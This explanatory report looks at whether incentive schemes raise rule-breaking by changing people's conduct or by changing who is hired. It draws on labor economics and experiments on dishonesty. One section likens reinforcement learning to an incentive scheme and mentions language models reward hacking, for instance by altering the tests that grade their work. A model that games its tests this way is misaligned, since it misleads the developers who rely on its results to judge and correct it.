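# Selection and Behavioral Change: Two Ways Incentive Schemes Produce Rule-Breakers

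## Two ways an incentive scheme can produce rule-breakers

An incentive scheme ties pay, promotion or dismissal to a measured result. Examples include paying commission on sales and dismissing the bank branch managers with the lowest figures. Employers adopt such schemes to get more of whatever they measure, and often they do. They may also get more rule-breaking, which means knowingly violating a rule, as in false reporting, theft or mis-selling (selling customers things they did not want or did not understand). This can happen in two different ways. The scheme may change how people behave, or it may change who comes to work under it.

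A hypothetical sales office shows the difference between the two. Ten people sell broadband contracts for a fixed monthly salary. Two of them each forge about ten contracts a month for customers who never agreed to anything, mostly to look busy. The other eight forge none, so the office produces about twenty false sales a month. In January the company replaces half of the salary with a commission on every contract. A year later the office produces sixty false sales a month.

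In one version of that year, the same ten people still work there. The two who were already forging contracts continue as before, producing twenty a month between them. The other eight have noticed that a doubtful contract now earns enough to buy a week's groceries, and each of them forges five a month, which adds forty and brings the total to sixty.

In the other version, nobody's conduct changes. Four of the eight honest salespeople resign because they earn less from commission on honest sales than they did from the old salary. The company advertises the four vacancies on the new terms, which appeal most to applicants who expect to pad their figures. The four people it hires each forge ten contracts a month, as they did in their previous jobs on a plain salary. The company now has six people forging ten contracts each, so the monthly total is again sixty.

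An incentive scheme can increase rule-breaking by changing how the same people act (behavioral change) or by changing the mix of people (selection). The mix can change when people apply and the employer hires, when people resign or the employer dismisses them (both forms of attrition), and when promotions determine who holds the senior posts. Economists call it sorting when people choose the jobs or pay schemes that suit their own traits.

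A line of arithmetic shows why the total cannot settle the matter. Let *p* be the share of staff who forge under any pay terms, *h* the number of contracts each of them forges in a month, and *l* the number each of the others forges. Then

false sales per head = *p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *l*.

Initially, *p* is 0.2, *h* is 10 and *l* is 0, which gives an average of two per person. If behavioral change raises *l* to 5 while *p* stays the same, the average rises to six. It also rises to six if selection raises *p* to 0.6 while *l* stays at 0. An auditor who has only the monthly totals can't tell these cases apart, because there is one equation and more than one unknown.

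### What happens when something changes

The difference matters when the company tries to reduce the forgeries. Suppose it withdraws the commission, restores the full salary and keeps everyone on. If eight ordinary salespeople had started forging for the money, they stop, and the office drops back to twenty false sales a month. If the increase came from the new recruits, the number of false sales stays the same, because the six forgers are still there, and it will fall only as they leave.

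The company could instead keep the commission and replace all ten people with ten chosen at random from its salaried offices, two of whom are forgers. Under behavioral change, the newcomers soon respond to the commission as their predecessors did, and the total climbs back to sixty. Under selection, the total starts at twenty and rises slowly, only as honest people resign and the kind of applicant the commission attracted before takes their place. The choice must be random because, if the company had advertised the posts on commission terms, forgers would have applied again and both versions would give sixty.

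A third possibility is to follow a salesperson who moves to an office that pays a salary. Someone who forged only for the commission will stop, while someone who would forge anywhere will continue. A researcher would want to follow many movers, because two of the original ten forged before any commission existed and a single case therefore proves little.

All of this assumes that people adjust promptly when their pay terms change, but they may not. Someone who has spent a year forging contracts knows which checks nobody runs, has excuses ready and may no longer feel bad about it. If the habit outlasts the commission, the office stays at sixty after the salary returns, and an observer wrongly concludes that the company had hired dishonest people. An employee who moves and takes the habit along can lead the observer to the same mistake. This is less of a problem when the company replaces the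 whole staff, because nobody with the habit remains, but not when it replaces only half, because the newcomers can learn the habit from those who stayed.

The predictions can also be hard to tell apart when the scheme attracts rule-breakers, because few people would cheat in any job. Some of the recruits may forge only when forging pays. The commission drew them in, which is selection, but they would stop forging if it ended, which looks like behavioral change.

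### Where the distinction comes from

Personnel economists, who study pay and employment inside firms, came to the distinction by asking why firms pay for output. Lazear (2003), in *Output-Based Pay*, compared three answers: such pay makes people work harder (incentives), keeps them from leaving (retention), or determines who takes the job (sorting). He wrote a manager's pay as *a* + *b*π, where *a* is a fixed sum, π is the firm's profit and *b* is the manager's share of it. If the aim is effort and the manager does not mind risk, the textbook answer is *b* = 1, so that the manager keeps every extra dollar the effort brings in. Sorting can work even when *b* is too small to make anyone work harder. In Lazear's example, a pajama maker is considering selling lingerie on the advice of a manager who knows that market but might be exaggerating its prospects. The firm sets *a* equal to *W*, the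 amount the manager could earn elsewhere, and adds a tiny share of the profit. A manager who privately expects a profit will accept, because the total would exceed *W*, and one who expects a loss will decline.

Lazear was writing about executives and projects, and in his example sorting favors the truthful. That depends on profit being hard for the manager to fake. Put a count of contracts in its place, and let one applicant expect *s* honest sales while another expects *s* honest sales and *f* forged ones. Whenever *W* lies between *a* + *bs* and *a* + *b*(*s* + *f*), only the forger wants the job. (Lazear had already measured the incentive and sorting effects separately at Safelite, an American windshield-replacement company, though for output and not for cheating.)

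Psychologists reached a similar idea through a dispute in the late 1960s and 1970s over whether behavior comes mainly from stable traits or from the situation a person is in. Schneider (1982), in *Interactional Psychology and Organizational Behavior*, objected that the two are hard to separate at work, because people choose settings that fit them and avoid or leave those that do not. A workplace therefore fills with rather similar people, and an observer can easily mistake conduct they brought with them for an effect of the workplace. He also criticized laboratory experiments for removing this self-selection by assigning participants to conditions at random, although removing it is useful to anyone who wants to isolate behavioral change.

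In a 1987 article titled "The People Make the Place", Benjamin Schneider turned the idea into what he called the attraction-selection-attrition cycle. As he restated it in *People Management in Work Organizations* (Schneider 2020), an organization depends on the people it attracts, the people it selects and the people who remain. Schneider uses "selection" to mean only the employer's choice among applicants, whereas the selection route includes all three of his stages as well as promotion.

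Billsberry (2004), in *ASA Theory*, reviewed tests of the cycle and found mixed results. In the largest, Schneider and three colleagues studied 12,739 managers from 142 organizations and found that managers' personality profiles differed from one organization to the next. But they were all established managers, so the result cannot show which stage of the cycle made those in the same organization alike, or whether years of working together contributed. Billsberry's own study tested the attraction stage directly. He compared the values of 621 applicants to nine British utility companies with those of people looking for similar work elsewhere, and with those of the companies' employees and senior managers. Applicants resembled others in their line of work, but once he allowed for that, they showed no particular match with the company they had applied to.

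An earlier experiment comes closer to the question of pay. Bretz, Ash and Dreher (1988), in *Do People Make the Place?*, showed students taped interviews with two fictional employers, one that rewarded individual merit and one that shared rewards according to how the whole organization did, and had each student accept an offer from one of them. Of the fourteen psychological needs measured beforehand, only the need for achievement differed between students who chose one employer and those who chose the other. The evidence that people sort themselves by employer is therefore weaker than the popularity of Schneider's account suggests, and neither study measured honesty. Schneider's cycle is still useful for identifying the points where a workforce's composition can change.

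The cycle's name leaves out promotion, but Schneider's rule is never to reward or promote someone who breaks the rules. His example is a star salesperson whose colleagues know that she cheats on her expense claims. He argues that everyone will find out and feel unfairly treated. In this report's terms, such a promotion can do damage through both selection and behavioral change. It puts a rule-breaker in a post where she may hire and judge others, and it lets her colleagues see what the company is prepared to overlook.

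After a scandal, people usually ask whether the firm had a few "bad apples", individuals who would have misbehaved in any firm, or was a "bad barrel", a firm whose pay, supervision and customs spoil the people inside it. *Empirical Investigation of the Causes and Effects of Misconduct* (Assadi, 2018) divides the variation in misconduct among American stockbrokers between the brokers and their firms. *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (2010), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies), also includes a third factor, the features of the particular decision a person faces.

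However, the split between apples and barrels does not fully match the two routes. The commission is part of the barrel in both versions of the sales office. In the second version, it corrupts no one but still fills the office with dishonest people. An investigator who blamed the six forgers as individuals would be right about them but would miss that the commission is why there were six.

Pinto, Leana and Pil make a more careful division in *Corrupt Organizations or Organizations of Corrupt Individuals?*, which considers organizations where corruption for personal gain has become widespread, such as a police department in which a large share of the officers take bribes. An organization may get there by hiring an abnormal proportion of corrupt people, by failing to stop corruption from spreading, or by triggering misconduct in members who were otherwise moral. The first is selection, and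 the other two are behavioral change. Pinto and colleagues also argue that firing everyone involved will probably not cure such an organization unless it finds and corrects the internal processes responsible. That is plausible, but it holds for both selection and behavioral change. If the sales office fires its forgers and keeps both the commission and the advertisement, the forgeries will return, either because the commission tempts honest staff or because the advertisement attracts new forgers. A relapse after dismissals therefore suggests a lasting cause in the organization, but doesn't show whether it works through selection or behavioral change.

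### Why anyone asks this about reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, a way of training computer programs, resembles an incentive scheme. It scores what a program does and adjusts the program so that high-scoring actions become more likely. The reward is the number that scores an action or a finished task. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In the cases discussed here, the policy is usually a language model, a program that produces text. Language models sometimes earn a high reward in a way their designers did not intend, for instance by altering the tests that grade their work. Researchers call this reward hacking.

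A developer who discovers that a model cheats is in roughly the position of a head office with sixty false sales on its books. Training resembles the case of the ten salespeople who stayed and changed their ways, because it changes one model and doesn't replace it. It also resembles keeping whoever has the best figures, because the procedure tries out many answers and makes the high-scoring ones more common. The choice of comparison affects what the developer should check and expect, in particular whether the model sometimes cheated before training and whether it will keep cheating once the reward is gone.

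## How the two routes are separated in data

A head office can start to separate selection from behavioral change if it knows what each person did before and after the pay terms changed. Edward Lazear found such records at Safelite, a windshield-replacement company whose computers counted the windows each installer fitted. Safelite paid its installers by the hour until January 1994, then moved them in stages over the next year and a half to a piece rate, which paid an average of $20 for each window installed. Anyone whose piece-rate earnings for the week fell below about $11 an hour still received that amount, roughly the old wage.

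### What Lazear found at Safelite

Lazear's *Performance Pay and Productivity* (2000) reports that output per worker rose by 44 percent. His 1996 working paper of the same title, which covers 3,707 installers over 19 months, shows how he divided the gain. Lazear first compared months worked on piece rates with months worked on hourly pay, adjusting for when the work was done because weather affects how many windshields break. This comparison mixes the two routes, since the installers on piece rates were not all the same people as those on hourly pay. He then repeated it with a separate baseline for each installer, so that only changes in the same person's output counted.

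The first comparison gave a coefficient of 0.36 and the second 0.20. Lazear measured output in logarithms, so these coefficients mean 43 and 22 percent more windows, though he read them as 36 and 20 percent. An installer who went through the switch therefore fitted about 22 percent more windows a day, roughly half of the total gain. The other half came from differences in who was working.

Lazear and Shaw's *Personnel Economics* (2007) repeats Lazear's half-and-half account. Hoffman and Stanton's *People, Practices, and Productivity* (2025), a recent survey of the field, instead describes Safelite's gain as "largely driven by sorting", but the working paper's regressions do not support that.

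The half that Lazear credited to sorting is less secure than the other half, because he got it by subtracting one coefficient from another. Safelite moved its low-wage areas to piece rates first, so part of the remainder may reflect the order of the switch rather than workers joining or leaving. The direct evidence on turnover fits what he expected. The monthly departure rate rose by about 0.7 percentage points, a fifth of its usual level. Productive installers had always been less likely to leave, and the difference grew under piece rates. The evidence on hiring is weaker. Recruits who joined after the switch fitted 3.00 windows a day, while colleagues who had joined on hourly pay fitted 3.17 once they were on piece rates. Lazear attributed the shortfall to inexperience and inferred that the recruits were better workers after allowing for experience.

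The cause of both halves is also somewhat uncertain. Cadsby, Song and Tapon (2005), in *Sorting and Incentive Effects of Pay-for-Performance*, point out that the guarantee made the new terms at least as generous as the old ones for everyone. Higher pay can attract better applicants and encourage existing staff even when it doesn't depend on output, so Lazear's data can't separate the effect of the piece rate from that of the extra money.

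Lazear measured output, not cheating, and the split between the two routes may be different for cheating. Even within Safelite, the switch affected output about equally through both routes but sick leave almost entirely through selection. Paid sick leave fell by almost 60 percent, but hardly at all for any given installer. People who took a lot of it left, and people who took little replaced them. Safelite had also discouraged the obvious way to cheat on a count of windows, which is to fit them badly and fast. An installer whose windshield broke had to replace it in his own time and pay for the glass.

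### An accounting with numbers

Suppose a company has a reliable count of cheating, and all its employees took an honesty test before they joined. It then introduces a bonus. The table shows the two groups of staff before the bonus and a year later.

| Group | Share of staff before | Cases in which they cheat, before | Share of staff after | Cases in which they cheat, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
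| Low scorers on the test | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| High scorers on the test | 80% | 5% | 60% | 10% |

If everyone handles the same number of cases, the average cheating rate is

before: 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5 = 10 percent

after: 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 10 = 26 percent.

Applying the new cheating rates to the old mix of staff shows how much of the 16-point rise comes from behavioral change. The average becomes 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 10 = 18, a rise of 8 points. Applying the old rates to the new mix shows how much comes from selection. The average becomes 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 5 = 15, a rise of 5 points. Together, these account for 13 of the 16 points.

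The other 3 points are the interaction between the two, which arises because the group that grew is also the group whose cheating rose more. Low scorers' share of staff rose by 20 points. Their cheating rate also rose by 20 points, while that of high scorers rose by 5, a difference of 15 points. Multiplying the change in share by this difference gives 0.2 × 15 = 3 points.

The interaction arises only when both the mix of staff and their conduct change, so preventing either change would have removed it. If the company had kept its old mix of staff, cheating would have reached 18 percent instead of 26, a difference of 8 points. If everyone's conduct had stayed the same, cheating would have reached only 15 percent, a difference of 11 points. These differences add up to 19 points, 3 more than the whole rise, because both include the 3-point interaction.

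The honesty test has to come before the bonus. If the company grouped its staff by whether they cheat under the bonus, an honest employee who started cheating would change groups, and the company would mistake a change in her conduct for a change in the mix of people.

### The Price equation

Biologists face the same problem when the average of some trait changes in a population, since individuals with the trait may have multiplied or the trait itself may have changed from parent to offspring. In 1970 the geneticist George Price published an equation that splits any such change into two terms. For cheating it reads

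change in the mean = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*.

Here *z* is a group's cheating rate before the scheme, Δ*z* is the change in that rate, and *w* is the group's growth, its size after the scheme divided by its size before. E is an average over the groups, weighted by their original shares of staff, and *w̄* is the average of *w*. Cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance of growth and cheating, which is positive when groups that cheated more before the scheme tended to grow more.

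If the company's headcount stays the same, the low scorers doubled, so their *w* is 2, while the high scorers shrank from 80 to 60 percent of staff, so theirs is 0.75. The average is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1, and dividing by it changes nothing. The covariance is the average of *w* times *z*, less the product of their averages:

Cov(*w*, *z*) = (0.2 × 2 × 30 + 0.8 × 0.75 × 5) − 1 × 10 = 15 − 10 = 5.

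The second term is the average of growth times the change in cheating:

E(*w*Δ*z*) = 0.2 × 2 × 20 + 0.8 × 0.75 × 5 = 8 + 3 = 11.

The Price equation therefore attributes 5 points to selection and 11 to behavioral change. It has no separate interaction term because it weights each group's change in conduct by the group's new size, which counts the interaction as change. Measuring the shift in the mix at the new cheating rates would be equally valid and would give 8 points to selection and 8 to change. Behavioral change can thus account for half of the rise or more than two thirds of it, depending only on the accounting method, so it is safer to report the 3-point interaction separately.

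The equation also holds whatever caused the change. A positive covariance shows that the more dishonest group grew, but the reason may have been something other than the bonus, such as a rival firm nearby hiring honest people. To attribute either term to the scheme, a researcher needs a way to estimate what would have happened without it.

### Following the same workers

The simplest design is Lazear's second comparison, which looks at changes within each person. This removes any lasting differences between people, so the changes that remain may reflect behavioral change. The comparison leaves out anyone the researcher observes under only one scheme, including everyone who joined after the switch.

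Pay is not the only thing that changes a person's behavior over time, because people also learn how to do the job better and how to cheat. *Tenure and Output*, which also uses Safelite's records, reports that installers produced 53 percent more after a year in the job than when they started. Someone who joined a few months before the switch would have become faster under any pay scheme. Lazear's controls for calendar time remove improvement that all installers shared, but newcomers improve faster than veterans, so some of their learning could still be mistaken for an effect of the piece rate.

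Employers also choose when to use each scheme. *Piece Rates, Fixed Wages, and Incentive Effects* uses nearly six months of payroll records for tree planters who worked sometimes on piece rates and sometimes on fixed wages. The firm chose the scheme according to planting conditions, so days on piece rates differed from days on fixed wages in more than the pay. Simple regressions on these records can therefore only show that the incentive effect lies between 5 and 32 percent of output on piece rates, a wide range given that the researchers could count every tree. Narrowing it requires a model of how the firm and its workers make their choices, which the study also develops.

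Cheating is harder to count than output such as trees or windows, because a company knows only about the cheating it discovers. If it audits more claims after introducing a bonus, the same employees will appear to cheat more even if their behavior has not changed.

### Following people who change employers

A researcher with records from many firms can watch what happens when people move between them. The usual model treats a person's cheating as a sum,

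cheating = person effect + firm effect + chance,

where the person effect goes with someone from job to job and the firm effect applies to everyone who works there. Movers make it possible to tell the two apart. If someone's record gets worse on joining a firm and improves on leaving it, and the same happens to others, the firm effect is large. Assadi's division of stockbrokers' misconduct between brokers and their firms is an analysis of this general type.

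Studies of movers in other professions have mixed results. Hoffman and Stanton cite research showing that doctors only partly adapt their practice style when they move to a new region, while teachers' effect on test scores seems to follow them to a new school district. The accuracy of star security analysts' forecasts depends partly on their firm.

This design is weak because people do not choose their new jobs at random, as Lazear and Shaw note in connection with pay and benefits. A salesperson may move to a commission-paying firm because she has already decided to start forging contracts. Her record gets worse when she arrives, and the model wrongly attributes the change to the firm. Adding the two effects together also assumes that a bad firm makes everybody worse by the same amount, which rules out any interaction between them. The firm effect also includes the influence of supervisors,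 customers and office customs as well as pay.

An incentive scheme can still be responsible for rule-breaking when person effects are large. These effects show that people differ in lasting ways, but not why so many of one kind ended up in the same firm. Finding out why requires comparing the people a scheme attracts with those it drives away. Barbara Biasi made this comparison in Wisconsin, after a reform let school districts move away from seniority-based pay. Effective teachers increasingly went to districts that adopted flexible pay, and Hoffman and Stanton report that this sorting accounts for about two thirds of those districts' relative gain in pupils' achievement.

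### Comparing assigned schemes with chosen ones

Experimenters can avoid most of these problems by assigning people to schemes at random. The groups are then alike on average, so any later difference between them is behavioral change. Random assignment also prevents the experiment from detecting selection. Petr Houdek criticized the whole field for this in a 2017 article, *A Perspective on Research on Dishonesty*. He argued that people outside the laboratory can enter or avoid settings that make cheating easy or profitable, and that most experiments on dishonesty remove that choice. Their results may be right about the average participant but still predict poorly how people who hold jobs in those settings behave.

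Schneider made a similar complaint about laboratory experiments. The complaint is about how widely the results apply, not whether they are correct. Experimenters can address it by letting participants choose among schemes, including one that allows cheating, as long as participants also work under a scheme they did not choose.

Cadsby and colleagues separated the two routes for output. They had 115 students at an Australian university make words out of sets of seven letters in three-minute rounds. One scheme was a piece rate of 20 cents a word and the other a flat payment of $2.20, so students who found more than 11 words earned more on the piece rate. The students chose a scheme for the first two rounds, alternated between the two schemes for the next four, and chose again for the last two. The middle rounds show how students who had chosen one scheme performed under both.

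| Scheme chosen at the start | Words per round on the flat payment | Words per round on the piece rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flat payment | 8.71 | 9.70 |
| Piece rate | 10.17 | 11.43 |

A firm that paid a piece rate and employed the students who wanted one would get 11.43 words a round, while a firm that paid a flat sum and employed the others would get 8.71. The gap of 2.72 words combines the effects of sorting and incentives, and Cadsby and colleagues divided it in two ways. Comparing the two groups on the flat payment attributes 1.46 words to sorting and leaves 1.26 for incentives. Comparing them on the piece rate attributes 1.73 to sorting and leaves 0.99 for incentives. The two estimates differ by 0.27 words, which is the interaction again, because students who wanted the piece rate also responded to it a little more.

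Economists often use the first division. Herbst (2025), in *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts*, splits the gap between people who chose a contract and people who declined it into two parts, the contract's effect on those who chose it and the difference that would have existed if nobody had been on it. Like the Price equation, this counts the interaction as behavioral change.

Sorting was the larger part either way, and it grew with experience. When Cadsby and colleagues regrouped the students by their final choice, the effect of sorting was more than two and a half times that of incentives. Many students had misjudged themselves at first, and 53 percent of those who initially picked the piece rate found fewer than 11 words a round and would have earned more on the flat payment. By the last two rounds, that share had fallen to 28 percent.

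The incentive effect may even be overstated, because the first flat round came before the first piece-rate round and students could have improved with practice. The piece rate added 1.13 words over all four middle rounds, but only 0.60 when Cadsby and colleagues compared the earlier piece-rate round with the later flat one, so that practice favored the flat payment.

Sorting probably outweighed incentives here but not at Safelite because these students could change schemes by ticking a different box. A Safelite installer who disliked piece rates had to find another employer, and the guarantee gave him little reason to look. The balance between the two routes therefore depends partly on how easily people can change schemes, which is much easier in a laboratory than in a job.

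### Drawing lots after people have chosen

A researcher can also ask people which pay scheme they want and then assign schemes by lottery. Christina Brown and Tahir Andrabi did this in a chain of private schools in Pakistan, in an experiment that Hoffman and Stanton describe in detail. They asked each teacher how to divide the next annual raise between a flat increase and one that depended on performance. The answers had about a one-in-three chance of taking effect, which gave teachers a reason to answer truthfully. The lottery then assigned a scheme to each school. Some schools gave teachers the raise they had asked for, some gave everyone a flat 5 percent, and some gave between nothing and 10 percent according to each teacher's rank within the school.

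Brown and Andrabi measured teachers' value-added, the part of the change in pupils' test scores that statisticians attribute to the teacher, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average). Before anyone's pay changed, teachers who wanted more than half of their raise to depend on performance had value-added 0.05 standard deviations higher than the others. This difference reflects sorting on ability and equals a third of the standard deviation of value-added among teachers.

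A second kind of sorting appeared after the lottery. Among teachers who got performance pay, those who had wanted it improved by 0.09, while those who had wanted a flat raise improved by only 0.01. The people who prefer a scheme can thus be the people it changes most, which produces the interaction in the worked example.

The result also illustrates Houdek's complaint. If half of all teachers were of each kind, assigning performance pay at random would produce an average gain of 0.05, while a school staffed entirely by teachers who volunteered for it would gain 0.09. If cheating followed the same pattern, with the people most ready to cheat for a commission also the keenest to be on one, experiments with random assignment would underestimate how much a commission increases cheating among the people who take commission jobs. Value-added data cannot show whether cheating does follow that pattern.

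Teachers could also move between schools in the chain, and those who left flat-pay schools for performance-pay schools had value-added 0.064 above the mean. Because few teachers moved, this created a gap of only 0.022 between the two kinds of school. That estimate covers a single year, and Hoffman and Stanton suggest that the long-run effect may be larger. It also includes only people already teaching in the chain, not those whom performance pay might have attracted to the profession or deterred from it.

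Herbst separated the routes by changing the terms after people had accepted them. He offered online data-entry workers a choice between a standard piece rate and an hourly wage that he set at random. Before work began, he raised some of the workers who chose the hourly wage to the highest wage on offer. These workers then had identical pay but had accepted different offers, so differences in their output reflect which offer each person had accepted. A 10 percent higher offer brought in additional workers whose productivity was higher by about 1.6 percent of the average. Hourly pay itself lowered output by about 6.4 percent of the average. However, the people who had accepted the lowest offers received the largest raises and may have worked harder out of gratitude, which would hide some of the selection.

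An experiment in Rwanda that Hoffman and Stanton mention comes closest to the sales office problem because it begins with the job advertisement. Clare Leaver and colleagues randomly chose districts in which to advertise teaching posts with performance pay and others in which to advertise them with a fixed wage. After the schools had hired, the researchers randomly assigned which of the two contracts the new teachers would work under. A sales company could do the same by advertising some posts on commission and others on salary, then assigning the pay at random after hiring. Differences between people on the same pay who had answered different advertisements would measure selection at entry, and differences between people who had answered the same advertisement but received different pay would measure behavioral change. The company would still have to wait years to learn who left or was promoted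 because of the commission, and it would need to count forged contracts in a way that did not depend on how closely it watched each group.

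## Who chooses a job where cheating pays

A commission is worth more to applicants who are willing to forge contracts, but whether forgers end up in most commission jobs depends on how much people mind forging and on what other employers offer. Economists measure this reluctance as a lying cost, the amount of money a person would give up to avoid lying or cheating.

Suppose a job lets people claim a bonus *b* for work they have not done, and nobody checks. Someone with lying cost *c* gains *b* − *c* by cheating, so anyone in the job whose *c* is below *b* will cheat. Another job, with nothing to lie about, pays *d* more than this one does before the bonus. A person who would cheat takes the cheatable job only if *b* − *c* is at least *d*, so *c* must be at most *b* − *d*. A person who would not cheat would lose *d* by taking the cheatable job, so they choose the other one.

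Suppose lying costs are spread evenly from 0 to 10, with *b* = 4 and *d* = 1. Under random assignment to the cheatable job, the 40 percent of staff with lying costs below 4 cheat. If people choose their jobs, only those with lying costs of 3 or less take the cheatable job, and all of them cheat. People with lying costs between 3 and 4, a tenth of the population, would cheat if assigned to that job but choose the honest one, because cheating would leave them less than *d* better off.

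The cheating rate in the job rises from 40 to 100 percent although nobody's lying cost has changed. The increase depends heavily on what the honest job pays. If it paid 1 less instead of 1 more, everyone would take the cheatable job and 40 percent would cheat, as under random assignment. A scheme therefore selects cheats partly because honest people can earn more elsewhere.

### What people pay to avoid lying

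A 2018 laboratory experiment in Munich measured people's reluctance to lie through a choice they made before they had a chance to lie. Participants could play a bad lottery for free or pay to play a good one. Both had a €12 prize, with a one in six chance of winning the bad lottery and a four in six chance of winning the good one. Participants stated the most they would pay for the good lottery under two rules. Under the first, the computer paid out the true result. Under the second, participants reported the result themselves and received whatever they reported.

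The price someone offers for the good lottery under self-reporting should reveal her lying cost, *c*. If *c* is below €12, she will lie to claim the prize after a loss. The good lottery cuts the chance of a loss from five in six to two in six, a difference of one half, so it is worth *c*/2 to her. Someone who would never lie values it at half of €12, or €6, under either rule (assuming she doesn't mind risk).

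Participants behaved roughly as this predicts. Those who later lied had offered less than a third as much for the good lottery as those who admitted a loss. When lying was impossible, the two groups' offers did not differ significantly, so a general dislike of paying for better odds does not explain the gap.

After people had chosen, a third of those willing to pay the going price of €1.50 for the good lottery were randomly assigned to the bad one anyway. Among people who lost in the bad lottery, those who had chosen it were more than twice as likely to lie as those who had tried to avoid it, a gap of over 40 percentage points. Both groups had the same opportunity to lie and the same money at stake, so the gap reflects selection. Participants who wanted the good lottery lied about equally often whether they got it or not, which suggests that being in a situation where lying would probably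 pay did not by itself make them more likely to lie.

The estimated lying costs were mostly at the extremes rather than spread evenly from 0 to 10. About 30 percent of participants had a lying cost of zero, about 50 percent would not lie even for €12, and only 20 percent were in between. In a population like this, a moderate change in the bonus changes few people's behavior, and the cheating rate depends mostly on who joins. However, the computer recorded the true results, and the minority of participants who felt observed lied less, so some of the measured lying cost may have been fear of looking bad.

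### Choosing a tournament

Real pay schemes differ in more than the opportunity to lie; a contest, for example, also rewards skill and carries risk. In *Selection, Tournaments, and Dishonesty*, Faravelli, Friesen and Gangadharan (2014) studied the choice between a piece rate and a tournament among 119 students at the University of Queensland. The students had five minutes to search 20 grids of numbers for pairs that add up to 10. Only ten grids had a solution, and the students knew that some had none. They then put their worksheets in a box, which stayed shut until everyone had left, and wrote on a separate slip how many solved grids they wished to report. The researchers later matched slips to worksheets by ID number to see who had lied and by how much.

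The piece rate paid one Australian dollar per reported grid. The tournament paired each student with a random opponent and paid two dollars per grid to whoever reported more, and nothing to the loser. Every student worked under both schemes, about half starting with each, and then chose one for a third round.

The share of students who lied rose from 45 percent under the piece rate to 63 percent in the tournament. The same students worked under both schemes, so the rise is behavioral change. The average overstatement grew from 3.29 grids to 4.22, while the number of grids students actually solved fell from 4.47 to 3.17. Faravelli and colleagues suggest that people who have decided to lie gain less from solving another grid, and that honest people become discouraged if they expect to compete against liars.

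Students were more likely to lie under the piece rate if they had worked under the tournament first. The share who lied under it was 36 percent among those who began with the piece rate and 55 percent among those who came to it from the tournament, and the average overstatement rose from 1.42 grids to 5.12. The pay was identical, so lying that began in the tournament seems to have continued after it ended. A lasting habit was one of the complications in the sales office, and something like it appeared here within a session of at most two hours. Because of this carry-over, the overall averages understate the effect of competition. In the first round alone, before any carry-over was possible, 36 percent lied under the piece rate and 68 percent in the tournament.

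When the students could choose, 41 of the 119 picked the tournament, including roughly 17 of 43 who had lied under both schemes (40 percent) and 8 of 33 who had never lied (24 percent). The gap would have closed if seven students had chosen differently. Men were also more than twice as likely as women to choose the tournament. After adjusting for sex, willingness to take risks and a few other traits, Faravelli and colleagues found that students who had lied were 9 to 16 percentage points more likely to choose it, depending on which earlier lies counted. These estimates are statistically significant, but the calculation clusters students by session, and with only about four sessions, this method often understates the uncertainty.

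The students' explanations support the idea that liars sorted themselves into the tournament. About 9 percent said that they planned to be dishonest, and four fifths of them chose the tournament. Another 9 percent said that they expected others to be dishonest, and none of them chose it. The 27 percent who had lied only in the tournament made much the same choices as honest students. They resemble the people in the worked example with lying costs between 3 and 4, who cheat if assigned to the job but avoid it if given the choice.

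Among students who chose the tournament, 66 percent lied, compared with 59 percent of those who chose the piece rate, and the average overstatements were 5.6 and 4.2 grids. Neither raw difference is statistically significant. A Tobit regression, which accounts for the many students who did not lie at all, finds significantly bigger lies in the tournament after adjusting for the order of the earlier rounds. Even so, 66 percent is far below the 100 percent of the worked example and hardly above the 63 percent who lied when everyone had to compete. Part of the reason is that some honest students wanted to compete. Those who had never lied and chose the tournament solved an average of 5.0 grids in it, compared with 2.4 when they had no choice. Lying under the piece rate had also become common by then, since every student had already been through a tournament.

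### A contest that did not attract liars

Dutcher, Glätzle-Rützler and Ryvkin (2016), in *Don't hate the player, hate the game*, gave students in Innsbruck a similar choice and got a different result. Their 196 participants added up sets of five two-digit numbers and marked their own work. In the first part, everyone earned €0.30 for each correct sum they reported, and they learned only after doing the sums that they would mark their own answers. In the second part, some stayed on this piece rate, some had to enter a contest, and some chose between the two. The contest paid €0.50 per sum to whichever of two opponents reported more and €0.10 per sum to the other.

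The contest greatly increased lying, especially among students who thought themselves worse than average. Among those assigned to it, these students claimed to have solved about 61 percent more sums than they had, while the others claimed 4 percent more. But students who had lied in the first part were no more likely to choose the contest, and students assigned to it lied more than those who had chosen it. Dutcher and colleagues conclude that contests increase dishonesty without particularly attracting dishonest people.

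They offer a reason for the disagreement with Faravelli and colleagues. Half of the Queensland grids had no solution, and students who had wasted time on them may have felt entitled to lie. Beliefs about rivals also complicated the choice in Innsbruck. Able students who chose the piece rate expected more lying in the contest, which may be why they stayed out. Some weak students entered and lied by more than they thought others would.

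A simpler explanation is that there was too little lying in the first part, where the average overstatement was only 0.58 sums. When nearly everyone reports honestly, an honest student looks the same as one who would lie for a better reward, so earlier lying can't predict much. The Queensland students had also tried both schemes before choosing, whereas the Innsbruck students had never been in the contest. The Innsbruck result is therefore better evidence that contests change behavior than that liars don't seek out contests.

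### Choosing a task that nobody can check

Petr Houdek criticized experiments on dishonesty for removing choice and later helped run three that restored it. In *Selection effects on dishonest behavior*, Houdek, Hudík and Vranka (2021) had 2,124 participants guess the results of dice or coins, so that skill and rivalry would not affect the decision. In the open version, participants entered a guess before seeing the result. In the silent version, they guessed in their heads, saw the result and then said whether they had been right. An honest person expects to earn the same from both versions.

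The first study involved 622 people in Czechia and China, who earned about $1.50 for each correct guess of whether a die would land on an odd or even number. A round had ten rolls, so honest players should average five correct guesses. Everyone played one round of the silent version and one of the open version. For the third round, the computer assigned a version to some participants, while the rest could pick one or leave it to chance. Of those with a choice, 30 percent picked the silent version and 25 percent the open one.

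| How participants came to play the silent version in round three | Correct guesses reported in their earlier silent round | Correct guesses reported in round three |
|---|---|---|
| Chose it | 6.56 | 7.33 |
| Left the choice to chance | 5.81 | 5.88 |
| Had no choice | 5.89 | 6.07 |

In the third round, people who had chosen the silent version reported 1.26 more correct guesses than people who had no choice. About half of this gap, 0.67, already existed in the earlier silent round, so it reflects who chose the silent version. The other 0.59 appeared afterward, when the choosers' reports rose by 0.77 and the other group's rose by only 0.18.

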